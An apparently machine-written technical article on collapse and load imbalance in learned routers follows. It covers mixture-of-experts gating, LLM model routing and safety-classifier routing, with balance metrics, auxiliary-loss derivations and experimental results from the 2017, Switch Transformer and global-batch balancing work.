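# Collapse and Load Imbalance in Learned Routers

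## What learned routers do and how they collapse

A learned router is the part of a machine-learning system that decides which of several options will handle each input. The options may be small networks inside one large model, complete language models with different prices, or classifiers that each look for one kind of harmful content. Routing lets a system hold many specialised parts while running only a few of them on any one input. However, learned routers are prone to routing collapse, in which a router drifts during training into sending nearly every input to one or two options, largely regardless of what the input is. Researchers also use the word "collapse" for several related conditions, and a measurement that detects one of these can miss another completely.

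### From scores to a choice

Suppose a system has four options and receives a request to explain a line of Python. The router computes one score per option, and the scores come out as 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0. Many routers then turn the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The usual function for this is the softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score $q_i$ and divides by the total:

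$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

Here the weights are 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. Top-k selection keeps the k options with the highest scores. With k = 2, only the first two options run, and the system adds their weighted outputs. Many designs first rescale the two weights to 0.73 and 0.27 so that they sum to one.

This structure is most familiar from the mixture-of-experts layer. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the idea to 1991, when Jacobs and colleagues combined several local expert networks through a "gating network". People still call a router a gate when its scores weight the outputs. A modern language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. An ordinary layer contains one feed-forward network, a block of weights that transforms every token in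 the same way. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts layer as replacing that network with n such networks, called experts, and a router that activates k of them. No one assigns the experts their specialties in advance.

The router itself is tiny. In the formulation of Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, it holds one vector $e_i$ per expert, multiplies it with the vector $u$ that represents the token at that depth, and applies a function such as the softmax. (A common alternative is the sigmoid, which puts each score between 0 and 1 separately, so the scores need not sum to one.) The layer's output is then

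$$h = u + \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i \, \text{FFN}_i(u)$$

where $\text{FFN}_i$ is expert i and $g_i$ its weight. For a sense of scale, Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with 51 of these layers, each with 384 routed experts, of which eight run on any one token. A single token therefore goes through 51 routing decisions and 408 expert calls, and uses about 13 billion of the model's 314 billion parameters.

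A company with several language models faces the same decision on a larger scale when it wants to send easy questions to cheap ones. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys these systems, in which the models are trained separately and the router is a software layer outside them. Usually k is one, because running two models costs more. A cost limit may narrow the choice first. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) defines the feasible set for a query as the models whose cost falls within the user's budget, and the router picks from that set. In a cascade, a closely related design, a cheap model answers first, and the system then decides whether a costlier one should try.

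Safety classifiers make a third kind of pool. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes RouteGuard, a system with five classifiers that cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. The router reads a conversation and writes out the set of domains to check, such as agent safety and cybersecurity together, so k varies between conversations. When k is zero, which is called the "null route", the system runs no classifier and treats the conversation as safe. A wrong null route lets a harmful conversation through unchecked, which is more serious than a bad choice in a mixture-of-experts layer, where one token's processing gets slightly worse.

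### Load, and why engineers want it even

An option's load is the share of inputs it receives over a stated window, such as a batch (the examples processed in one training step). When k is larger than one, load can be counted in two ways. *Beyond Independent Optimization* (2026), a survey of efficiency methods, counts the share of tokens that reach an expert, so the balanced figure is k/N for N experts, or 3.125 percent for 64 experts with two chosen. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) counts the share of all routing slots, so the balanced figure is 1/N. The ratios between experts are the same under both conventions, but a percentage is ambiguous unless the convention is stated.

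One reason to want even loads is that experts learn only from the tokens they receive. A token produces no gradient, the signal training uses to adjust weights, for experts the router did not select. An expert with almost no tokens therefore hardly trains, while busy experts improve and the router sends them still more tokens. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) reduces this feedback loop to two experts and a single equation.

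The other reason is hardware, and it would remain even if every expert were perfectly trained. Large models spread their experts over many processors. At each layer, the system sends every token to the devices that hold its chosen experts, then sends the results back. The step ends only when the slowest device has finished. If four devices hold one expert each and share 1,000 tokens evenly, each handles 250. With loads of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, one device handles 700 and the others 100 each. If time grows in proportion to tokens, the step takes 2.8 times as long, and three of the four devices are idle for six-sevenths of it. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives both reasons: rarely used experts get too little gradient, and heavily used ones become bottlenecks.

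The two reasons can conflict. If a training corpus is mostly English prose, a sensible division of labour may well be uneven. Li describes a persistent tension between the uneven way knowledge divides and the even division of work that lets machines run best.

### Measuring a load of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent

Four experts with these loads, under top-1 selection, are enough to show how the common measures behave. The mean load is 25 percent.

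MaxVio (maximal violation), introduced by Wang, Gao and colleagues, is the largest load minus the mean load, divided by the mean load. Here it is (70 − 25)/25 = 1.8, and zero would mean perfect balance. Adding one gives the busiest expert's load as a multiple of its fair share. That multiple is 2.8, the same factor by which the hardware step above slowed down.

The coefficient of variation uses all four loads and is their standard deviation divided by their mean. The deviations from the mean of 25 are 45, −15, −15 and −15. The mean of their squares is 675, so the standard deviation is about 26, and dividing it by 25 gives 1.04.

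Entropy measures how evenly the traffic is spread across experts. If $f_i$ is expert i's share of the traffic, the entropy is $-\sum_i f_i \ln f_i$, which is 0.94 here against a maximum of ln 4 = 1.39. This number is hard to interpret by itself, so *Mixture of Wide Experts* raises *e* to that power to get an effective number of experts. Here the result is 2.56, which means the traffic is about as spread out as if two and a half experts shared it equally.

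| Loads (percent) | MaxVio | Coefficient of variation | Entropy | Effective number of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 1.8 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 2.56 |
| 70, 30, 0, 0 | 1.8 | 1.15 | 0.61 | 1.84 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1.73 | 0 | 1 |

The two middle rows have the same MaxVio, although in one of them two experts receive no tokens. MaxVio depends only on the busiest expert and the mean, so it suits the hardware question better than the learning question. An expert can receive at most every token, so the maximum MaxVio is N/k − 1, which is 3 for the toy example and 47 for a Motif 3 layer. A MaxVio of 2 is therefore severe in the toy example but fairly mild in a Motif 3 layer.

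MaxVio also depends on how many batches it is computed over. If a different expert takes the 70 percent in each of four batches, every batch has a MaxVio of 1.8, but the MaxVio over all four together is zero. Wang, Gao and colleagues therefore report a batch version, which is relevant to training speed, and a global version over a whole validation set, which is relevant to whether all the experts get used in the long run.

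### Four conditions that share a name

The survey *Beyond Independent Optimization* warns that "collapse" refers to different concepts with different thresholds. It flags any expert that receives less than its balanced share, but doesn't treat the flag as proof of collapse. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) calls an expert "starved" only when it receives less than 5 percent of its balanced share. In the running example, the balanced share is 25 percent and the three quiet experts receive 10 percent each, so the first rule flags all three. The second flags none, because its threshold is 1.25 percent. A more careful threshold would not remove the ambiguity, because people use "collapse" for at least four different things.

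Unequal load is the mildest routing problem. For example, a router might send prose to one expert and code, mathematics and Korean to three others. If 70 percent of the text is prose, the first expert gets most of the work, but the router still chooses experts based on the input, and each expert works on material that suits it.

In routing collapse, the router's choice depends little or not at all on the input. For example, it might send 97 of every 100 tokens to the first expert, whether they come from a poem or a proof. Wang, Gao and colleagues define the condition as a model consistently selecting only a few experts, which keeps the others from training sufficiently. Collapse also occurs outside mixture-of-experts models. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) trained routers to pick a language model for each query, and they picked the small Gemma-4-E2B almost every time.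 Their accuracy was 79.3 percent, the same as always giving the most common answer, whether they used all 13 input features, only the length features, or all but the length features.

A router that puts nearly all its weight on one expert for a given input has not necessarily collapsed. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, point out that total loads can stay balanced even if this happens on every input, provided that different inputs favour different experts. They also note that a softmax weight never reaches exactly zero while the scores are finite, so a collapsed softmax router still gives the neglected experts tiny weights. Under top-k selection, those experts receive no inputs.

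In silent collapse, the loads stay balanced. Each of four experts still gets 25 percent of the load, but their outputs have shrunk so much that deleting all four hardly changes the text the model generates. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this in very sparse language models and therefore distinguish balanced assignment from actual use.

Experts can also contribute to the output but duplicate one another. For example, four experts might each receive 25 percent of the inputs and all contribute, yet swapping the second for the third makes no difference because both have learned the same thing. The load is balanced, but the experts lack specialisation. Specialisation is the degree to which options differ in what they do well and receive the inputs that suit them. Li, Jin and colleagues, in a blog post on expert collapse, group this redundancy with weak outputs as "under-specialization".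 The two problems differ, though, because deleting all the experts does harm when they are redundant and almost none when they have silently collapsed.

One sign of missing specialisation is a router that gives all experts similar weights. *How to Loop MoE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures this by dividing the highest router weight by the weight of the median-ranked expert, so a router that weights all experts equally scores 1. A high score doesn't guarantee specialisation, because a router could strongly weight one expert for code and another for prose even when both compute the same function.

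Li, Jin and colleagues are largely right that MaxVio, entropy and the coefficient of variation measure the same thing in different ways, although the table shows that entropy separates two cases that MaxVio does not. All three use only the loads, so when each expert's load is 25 percent, each metric gives the same value for a healthy layer, a silently collapsed one and a layer of four duplicates.

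### How routed systems differ

Whether the options train together with the router makes a large difference to what collapse costs. In a mixture-of-experts model they usually do. Xu and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which expert i's output changes at the rate

$$\dot{E}_i = -\eta \, p_i \, (\text{output} - \text{target})$$

where $p_i$ is the weight that the router gives the expert and $\eta$ is the experts' learning rate relative to the router's. An expert with weight 0.01 moves at one-seventieth of the speed of an expert with weight 0.7, so neglect by the router keeps it poor. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the other kind of system, with options fixed beforehand. A language model that receives no queries for a month is exactly as good at the end of it. The same holds for RouteGuard's classifiers, each of which Mo and colleagues trained separately on its own domain. Collapse in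 such a pool wastes abilities that already exist, whereas in a jointly trained model it can prevent them from forming.

Systems also differ in the feedback available for training the router. Counterfactual feedback is information about how an option that was not chosen would have done on the same input. A benchmark can supply it by running every option on every query, which for 1,000 queries and 11 language models means paying for and grading 11,000 answers. The log of a working service holds only 1,000 answers, one per query. Moslem and Kelleher describe both kinds of training data and note that logs have a selection bias, because whoever or whatever assigned the queries also determined which outcomes were recorded. With full feedback, it is possible to compute an oracle router, an ideal router whose choices are based on how every option would do, and to measure how far a real router falls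 short of it. Without that feedback, a router that stops choosing an option also stops collecting evidence that might show the option was good.

The last difference is the target load. In mixture-of-experts training, the target is usually an equal share for each expert. Elsewhere, it depends on capacity. A person who reviews suspected fraud can read only so many cases in a day, so two reviewers with different hours should get different loads. Mixture-of-experts layers can also have capacity limits. Li, Rothermel and colleagues give 2 as a common capacity factor, meaning that an expert can accept twice its balanced load. In the example with 1,000 tokens, the busy expert could take 500 of its 700 tokens, and the other 200 would go to the next-best expert or skip the layer.

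The inputs determine the correct load for each safety classifier. Mo and colleagues define the correct set for a conversation as every domain in which it contains a violation, or the empty set if it contains none. The correct load for a cybersecurity classifier is therefore the base rate of cybersecurity violations, however low that is. Suppose that 1,000 conversations include 900 harmless ones, 70 with hate speech and 10 with each of three other kinds of harm, with no overlap. A perfect router sends the 900 harmless conversations to the null route and 70, 10, 10 and 10 to the four classifiers. MaxVio across the classifiers is 1.8, even though every conversation is routed correctly. A router that sent 25 harmful conversations to each classifier would reduce MaxVio to zero but send at least 45 of them to the wrong classifier.

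## The 2017 mixture-of-experts layer and the Switch Transformer loss

Routing collapse can occur in a mixture-of-experts model even when the data is good and the code is correct. When the router and the experts train together, a small early lead for one expert tends to grow until that expert receives most of the tokens. The standard remedy is an auxiliary balancing loss, a term in the training objective that penalises unequal loads. It comes from a 2017 Google paper and took its usual form in Google's Switch Transformer of 2021. In 2025 a team at Alibaba showed that many training frameworks counted load over very few sequences at a time, which made the loss far stricter than necessary and kept experts from specialising.

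### How a small lead grows

In the simplified layer that Xu and colleagues analysed, each expert learns at a speed proportional to its router weight $p_i$. The router's scores move as well. Under the same squared error, gradient descent changes expert i's score at the rate

$$\dot{q}_i = p_i \, (E_i - \text{output}) \, (\text{target} - \text{output})$$

so the score rises whenever the expert's own output $E_i$ lies on the target's side of the combined output. Suppose the target is 1 and two equally weighted experts output 0.2 and 0.1. The combined output is 0.15. The first expert's score rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.85, or about 0.021, and the second's falls at the same rate. By the time the weights reach 0.6 and 0.4, the first expert is learning 1.5 times as fast as the second. That widens the gap between their outputs, and the scores then move apart faster still. Top-k selection strengthens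 the loop, since unselected experts get no gradient.

One expert can lead on every input, instead of each leading on a different kind, probably because much of what a language model learns early, such as which words are common, helps with all text. An expert that has learned slightly more of this than the others has an advantage on every input.

Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013) described this loop in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, four years before the 2017 layer. The experts that did best on the first few examples received more weight, trained more and came to dominate the rest. Their networks ran every expert and mixed all the outputs, so the loop doesn't depend on top-k selection. To prevent it, they put a hard limit on the running total of weight each expert received. Whenever an expert's total exceeded the average by more than a fixed margin, they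 set its weight to zero for that example and rescaled the others. They lifted the limit for a final phase of training. On handwritten digits shifted by a few pixels, four experts in the first layer divided the images by position, and four in the second divided them by digit. The experts were both balanced and specialised, though positions and digits were about equally common in this task.

### The point at which equal use becomes unstable

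*A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* strips the loop down to two scores. Each time the router picks an expert, that expert's score gets a reward of strength $a$, while all scores decay towards zero at a rate $\gamma$. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities after dividing them by a temperature $T$, and a low temperature exaggerates small differences. Averaged over many small steps, the difference $y$ between the two scores follows

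$$\dot{y} = a \tanh\frac{y}{2T} - \gamma y + h$$

Here $h$ is any constant advantage that the data or design gives the first expert. The tanh term equals the first expert's share of the load minus the second's.

With no such advantage, equal use is always an equilibrium, but not always a stable one. For small $y$ the tanh is close to $y/2T$, so a small lead changes at the rate $(a/2T - \gamma)\,y$. If $a$ is below $2\gamma T$, decay outweighs reward and the lead dies out. If $a$ is above $2\gamma T$, the lead grows exponentially until the tanh levels off. With $\gamma = T = 1$, the threshold is $a = 2$. Solving the equation gives an even split for $a = 1.5$, a split of about 75 to 25 percent for $a = 2.2$, which is only a tenth above the threshold, and about 93 to 7 for $a = 3$.

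The model also shows why collapse tends to persist. With $a = 4$, the favoured expert holds about 98 percent of the load. It keeps its lead until the constant advantage $h$ favours the other expert by more than 1.07, and removing whatever caused the original lead changes almost nothing. Penalising load directly works better. If the rule subtracts $\rho$ times an expert's excess load from its reward, the effective feedback falls to $a - \rho$, and for $a = 3$ a penalty of $\rho = 1$ is enough to make equal use stable again.

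For N experts, equal use becomes unstable at $a = N\gamma T$, but the paper doesn't work out where the loads end up after that. A bigger limitation is that the scores in the equation ignore the input, so it can't represent a healthy router that sends code to one expert and prose to another. The paper covers some of this gap with small trained models. In one, two experts with a bottleneck of four units classified handwritten digits. A built-in preference for one expert unbalanced the loads and lowered accuracy, and a balancing penalty undid much of both effects. With wider experts, collapse hardly affected accuracy, because one expert could do the whole task.

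### Uneven loads before any training

The loop needs an initial lead to amplify, and real routers often start with a large one. *Robust Experts* (2025) points out that random weights and random batches give experts unequal scores before the first gradient step. Some experts may then never receive a gradient (the "dying expert" phenomenon).

The size of the initial lead depends on the hidden states, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick studied routers at random initialisation in *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training* (2026). Even a random router spreads tokens over the experts if their hidden states differ, but it sends them all to the same few experts if the hidden states are nearly alike.

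A little algebra shows why. Let $c$ be the average hidden state of a batch. Expert i's score for a token $x$ splits into two parts:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot c + w_i \cdot (x - c)$$

The first part of each expert's score is the same for every token. Suppose it is 0.9, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.8 for four experts, and the second part always lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The first expert's score is then at least 0.7 and no other score exceeds 0.4, so the router sends every token to the first expert. The load is 100, 0, 0 and 0 percent before the router has learned anything.

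Hidden states can grow more alike as a network gets deeper, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick recommend multiplying each layer's contribution by $1/\sqrt{L}$, where L is the number of layers. They also recommend Muon, an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) that many recent models use instead of the older AdamW.

*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) complicates the advice about Muon. It compared Muon with AdamW in models with 55 and 108 million active parameters. Under Muon, the inputs to the first router came to share a direction early in training. In the smaller model, their average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) was about 0.4, against 0.07 under AdamW. The busiest of the 32 experts averaged four to seven times its fair share for hundreds of steps, even with a balancing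 mechanism running. Subtracting the batch average from the router's input removed the overload and barely changed the model's loss, which is good evidence that the shared direction caused the overload.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. As Hernanz notes, the earlier comparison used no balancing mechanism, one random seed and the same learning rate for both optimisers, and even in that comparison Muon didn't help in the first layer of models without the depth scaling. Muon may make the load more even in most layers but less even in the first.

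### Noisy selection and two losses

In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) built the layer that current models descend from. They placed it between two recurrent layers of a language model. The largest version had 131,072 experts, and the models typically ran only four of them on each word. Their router settled on the same few experts, which they explained in the same way as Eigen and colleagues, but they used a soft constraint instead of a hard limit.

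Part of that pressure was noise. The router's score for expert i was

$$H_i(x) = (x \cdot W_g)_i + \varepsilon_i \cdot \text{softplus}\big((x \cdot W_{\text{noise}})_i\big)$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution, $W_g$ and $W_{\text{noise}}$ are learned matrices, and $\text{softplus}(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$ keeps the size of the noise positive. The layer kept the k highest noisy scores and applied a softmax to those alone. Shazeer and colleagues started both matrices at zero, so that at first every score was pure noise with a standard deviation of ln 2, about 0.69. Each expert was equally likely to win any word, however similar the hidden states were. They did this because an overloaded expert could exhaust a device's memory before the balancing losses had time to work, but it also avoids the uneven start that a random router can have.

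The first of the two balancing losses acts on an expert's importance, which is the sum of the weights $G_i(x)$ that the router gives the expert over a batch:

$$L_{\text{importance}} = w_{\text{importance}} \cdot \text{CV}\Big(\sum_x G(x)\Big)^2$$

CV is the coefficient of variation. If the importances of four experts are in the ratio 70:10:10:10, the squared CV is 1.08.

Equal importance doesn't guarantee equal load. One expert might receive ten words at a weight of 0.9 and another ninety words at 0.1, which gives both an importance of 9. The second loss therefore acts on the number of words, but a count poses a problem for gradient descent. A slight change in a score usually leaves the selection as it was, so the derivative of the count is zero. The noise solves this, because it gives every expert some probability of selection, which changes smoothly with the score:

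$$P(x, i) = \Phi\left(\frac{(x \cdot W_g)_i - t_i(x)}{\sigma_i(x)}\right)$$

Here $t_i(x)$ is the k-th highest noisy score among the other experts, $\sigma_i(x)$ is the size of the noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If an expert has a score of 1.0 before noise, the score to beat is 1.5, and the noise has size 0.5, the expert's probability of being selected is $\Phi(-1)$, or about 0.16. Summing these probabilities over the batch gives a smooth estimate of each expert's load. The load loss is the squared CV of these estimates across experts, multiplied by a weight $w_{\text{load}}$.

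An appendix reports tests of both losses on a model with 256 experts, trained for ten passes over a corpus of news sentences. The tests measure quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between at each position, so lower is better.

| Weight of importance loss | Weight of load loss | Perplexity | Largest load divided by mean load |
|---|---|---|---|
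| 0 | 0 | 39.8 | 17.80 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 35.6 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 35.7 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 35.6 | 1.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 35.7 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 35.7 | 1.07 |

Without either loss, the busiest expert handled 17.8 times the average load, or about 28 percent of all words, since each word went to four of the 256 experts. Each of the five balancing settings cut perplexity by about four points, with little difference between them even when both weights varied by a factor of 100. The table has only one model per setting, but the gap between the unbalanced model and the balanced ones is about forty times the spread among the balanced models.

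In the same paper, a balanced model with only 32 experts reached a perplexity of 39.7, practically the same as the unbalanced model with 256. The CV of the unbalanced model's load was 3.01, and dividing 256 by $1 + 3.01^2$ gives an effective number of experts of about 25, based on squared shares rather than the usual entropy. The close match with 32 is partly luck, but both numbers suggest that roughly nine-tenths of the experts added almost nothing.

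### The Switch loss

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) simplified the layer in *Switch Transformers*. They sent each token to a single expert, although earlier researchers had thought a router needed more than one to learn, and replaced the two balancing losses with one that doesn't need noise.

One way to arrive at their formula is to start from the squared loads. Let $f_i$ be the fraction of a batch's tokens that go to expert i. The quantity $N\sum f_i^2$ is 1 when all N loads are equal and larger otherwise (it equals one plus the squared CV). It would make a good penalty, except that $f_i$ is a count and has no useful derivative. The average probability $P_i$ that the router gives expert i over the batch does vary smoothly, and it usually rises and falls with $f_i$. Replacing one of the two factors gives the Switch loss:

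$$\text{loss} = \alpha \cdot N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, P_i$$

The gradient flows only through $P_i$, and the counts act as fixed prices. If the first expert has 70 percent of the tokens and the others 10 percent each, probability placed on the first expert costs seven times as much as probability placed on any other. For a single token with router probabilities $p_j$, in a batch of $B$ tokens, the derivative with respect to expert j's score is

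$$\frac{\alpha N}{B} \; p_j \Big( f_j - \sum_i f_i \, p_i \Big)$$

Training therefore lowers the scores of experts whose load is above the average load, weighted by the token's routing probabilities, and raises the others. If the token's probabilities are 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, the weighted average is 0.43. Ignoring the constant factor, the derivative of the loss with respect to an expert's score is 0.149 for the busy expert and −0.050 for each of the others.

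The derivative shrinks as the router becomes more confident. When the router gives the busy expert a probability of 0.99 for a token, the derivative is only 0.006, about a twenty-fifth as large. This is useful in a healthy model because the loss mostly moves borderline tokens. But if a collapsed router is 99 percent confident about every token, the penalty has almost no effect on it. With plain gradient descent, the Switch loss should be much better at preventing collapse than at reversing it.

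The multiplier N keeps the loss at $\alpha$ under equal loads for any number of experts. Fedus and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the main objective. Later work suggests that the exact value matters little within a reasonable range. Across more than 2,000 training runs, Li, Rothermel and colleagues found that balancing settings had small effects compared with the number and size of the experts, although a few badly chosen combinations did harm.

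For the running example, with f = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and P = (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15), the loss without $\alpha$ is

$$4 \times (0.7 \times 0.55 + 3 \times 0.1 \times 0.15) = 1.72$$

against 1 for equal loads. Fedus and colleagues say that a uniform distribution minimises the loss, but this isn't strictly true. Take two experts with f = (0.6, 0.4) and P = (0.4, 0.6). The loss is 2 × (0.24 + 0.24) = 0.96, which is below 1 although the loads are unequal. Ten tokens are enough to produce this. Six of them prefer the first expert very slightly, with a probability of 0.51, and the other four give it only 0.235.

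Su and Liu (2026), in *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE*, give an exact identity that explains the discrepancy. With one expert per token, and $u$ for the vector whose entries are all 1/N, it reads

$$N \sum_i f_i P_i = 1 + N \lVert P - u \rVert^2 + N \, (f - P) \cdot (P - u)$$

The middle term is never negative and is zero only when the average probabilities are equal. The last term measures the mismatch between counts and probabilities, and can be positive or negative. In the example with two experts, the middle term is 0.04 and the last term is −0.08.

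A more worrying case is when the probabilities are almost equal but the counts are not. If the router assigns the first of two experts a probability of 0.501 for every token, that expert receives every token, yet the loss is only 1.002. The derivative is large here, so training would soon disturb this state. Still, a loss near 1 in a training log doesn't show that the loads are equal, so engineers should check the counts directly.

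*ϕ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) objects more broadly that losses of this kind don't minimise any well-defined objective over the whole data distribution, because they depend on the counts in each small batch. Another objection is that the penalty doesn't account for which expert suits a token, so it can conflict with the language-modelling objective. Partly for that reason, many later models balance mainly with a bias added to each expert's score. The loss is still widely used, though. According to Hernanz, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3 combine it with such a bias, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses the loss alone.

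### Expert capacity and dropped tokens

A balancing loss works on averages, so any one batch can still overload an expert. The Switch Transformer ran on Google's TPU chips, which need to know the size of every array before the program starts. Fedus and colleagues therefore gave each expert a fixed number of places:

$$\text{expert capacity} = \frac{\text{tokens per batch}}{\text{number of experts}} \times \text{capacity factor}$$

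Tokens that skip the layer because their expert is full are called dropped tokens, although they continue unchanged to the next layer.

Capacity limits restrict the work each expert does, but they don't make the router more balanced. Suppose a router sends 70 percent of 1,000 tokens to one expert and 10 percent to each of three others. A capacity factor of 1 gives each expert 250 places, so the busiest expert drops 450 tokens. The other three have 450 empty places between them, which the hardware processes anyway. Avoiding all drops would require a capacity factor of 2.8, and the layer would then process 2,800 places for 1,000 tokens.

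With the balancing loss on, the model typically dropped less than 1 percent of tokens, and small capacities worked well. Lowering the capacity factor from 2 to 1 raised the speed of the 128-expert Switch model from 860 to 1,000 examples per second. This slightly reduced quality after a fixed number of steps, but cut the time to reach a set quality threshold from 72.8 hours to 62.8. Newer software can run experts on batches of uneven size without dropping tokens. Li, Rothermel and colleagues found a small but consistent gain from this "dropless" routing.

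### Counting load over a wider batch

The Switch loss formula doesn't specify which tokens to count. Large training runs divide each global batch, the set of sequences used for one weight update, into micro-batches of a few sequences that each device processes separately. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Demons in the Detail* that most open training frameworks computed the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged the results. A micro-batch often contains text from just one source.

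Suppose four devices hold 250 tokens each, the first of prose, the second of code, the third of mathematics and the fourth of Korean. A router has learned to send each subject to its own expert with a probability of 0.91, leaving 0.03 for each of the others. Computed over all 1,000 tokens, each expert's load is 25 percent and the loss is 1. Computed on the code device alone, one expert's load is 100 percent and the loss is 4 × 0.91 = 3.64. The loss is the same on the other three devices, so the average is also 3.64. Training then pushes every code token away from the code expert, because balancing the load on that device requires sending about three-quarters of the code to the experts for prose, mathematics and Korean. The same happens on every device, and all four experts end up receiving a mixture of all four subjects.

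To fix this, the devices add up their counts, and each uses the global $f_i$ in its own loss. They don't need to share the probabilities, because the loss is linear in $P_i$, so averaging the local losses gives the same result as computing one loss from the global average. With 64 experts, each device exchanges only 64 numbers per layer. If the global batch is too large to process at once, the devices keep a running count until the weight update.

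Qiu and colleagues trained models of three sizes, each of which routes every token to four experts. The table compares the narrowest and widest counts for three of their set-ups. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8k is a set of school mathematics problems. Both are scored in percent.

| Total parameters and training tokens | Sequences per count | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8k |
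|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion, 120 billion tokens | 4 | 8.167 | 41.63 | 13.57 |
| 3.4 billion, 120 billion tokens | 512 | 8.038 | 43.48 | 15.31 |
| 15 billion, 400 billion tokens | 16 | 5.778 | 59.99 | 48.07 |
| 15 billion, 400 billion tokens | 512 | 5.603 | 60.78 | 54.28 |
| 43 billion, 120 billion tokens | 8 | 5.862 | 54.98 | 42.08 |
| 43 billion, 120 billion tokens | 128, plus a running count | 5.779 | 57.30 | 46.32 |

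The perplexity gains are modest but appear at every size. Individual benchmark results are noisier, and the 15-billion-parameter model's score on a Chinese knowledge test fell very slightly. The change adds almost no computation. In the smallest model, taking the count over eight sequences instead of two helped more than raising the number of active experts from four to six, which does require more computation.

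A wider count includes more tokens and more varied ones, and the larger sample alone might help by reducing noise. Qiu and colleagues separated the two effects by drawing a random sample from the global batch that was only as large as a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the full global count (8.038) and well below the micro-batch result (8.167), so the variety of the text explains nearly all the gain. Weakening the micro-batch loss helped much less, with perplexity at 8.154 for half the usual weight and 8.159 for an eighth.

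Switching to the global count earlier in training also gave lower perplexity. In the 3.4-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens, perplexity was 7.199 with the global count from the beginning and 7.383 with the micro-batch count throughout. Switching to the global count after a tenth of the training gave 7.283, and switching halfway gave 7.322. Using the micro-batch count for just the first tenth therefore removed almost half of the benefit, which fits other findings that routing choices become fixed early in training.

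The choice of loss also affected which experts processed which subjects. With the micro-batch loss, each expert's share of the tokens was nearly the same for code, mathematics and English literature. With the global loss, some experts received a clearly larger share of the tokens from particular subjects than others did. Chinese law, literature and instructions had many of these heavily used experts in common, but hardly any overlapped with those for code.

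Shared directions in the hidden states may explain why narrow counts are so damaging. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, modelled each hidden state as a common vector plus an individual part. They proved, for a simplified balancing loss and small scores, that a router close to the loss's minimum must give all experts the same score for the common vector. The loss therefore trains the router to ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common. This is mostly uninformative in a varied batch, but in a micro-batch of pure code it includes the fact that the text is code. They offer this only as a possible explanation and didn't test it by training models. They found the predicted pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model trained with the loss, and not in Trinity Mini, trained without it, but the two models also used different optimisers.

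Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues at Amazon later confirmed the main result in *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), using a setting where the right division of labour is known. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, using 32 experts and four per token, so that each language could have four experts of its own. They also built a comparison router that sent the half of the tokens most typical of a language to that language's experts and let the model route the rest freely. It beat every fully learned router they tried. For the learned routers, they compared 98 combinations of balancing method, balancing strength and number of sequences over which load was counted. When they balanced over single sequences, weaker balancing made the experts more specialised but left more of them underused. Counting load over more sequences eased this trade-off, and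 with enough sequences all four balancing methods did well. The effect also appeared in a model with 9.6 billion parameters.

Global counting slows training because loads that are equal over the whole batch can be unequal on the hardware at any moment. In the 43-billion model, a training step took 1.64 seconds with the global count and 1.55 with the micro-batch count. Only about one percentage point of this 5.8 percent slowdown came from exchanging the counts, and most of the rest came from waiting for busy experts. Qiu and colleagues then added a micro-batch loss at 1 percent of the global loss's weight, which cut the step to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

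## Balancing with a bias instead of a loss, from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K3

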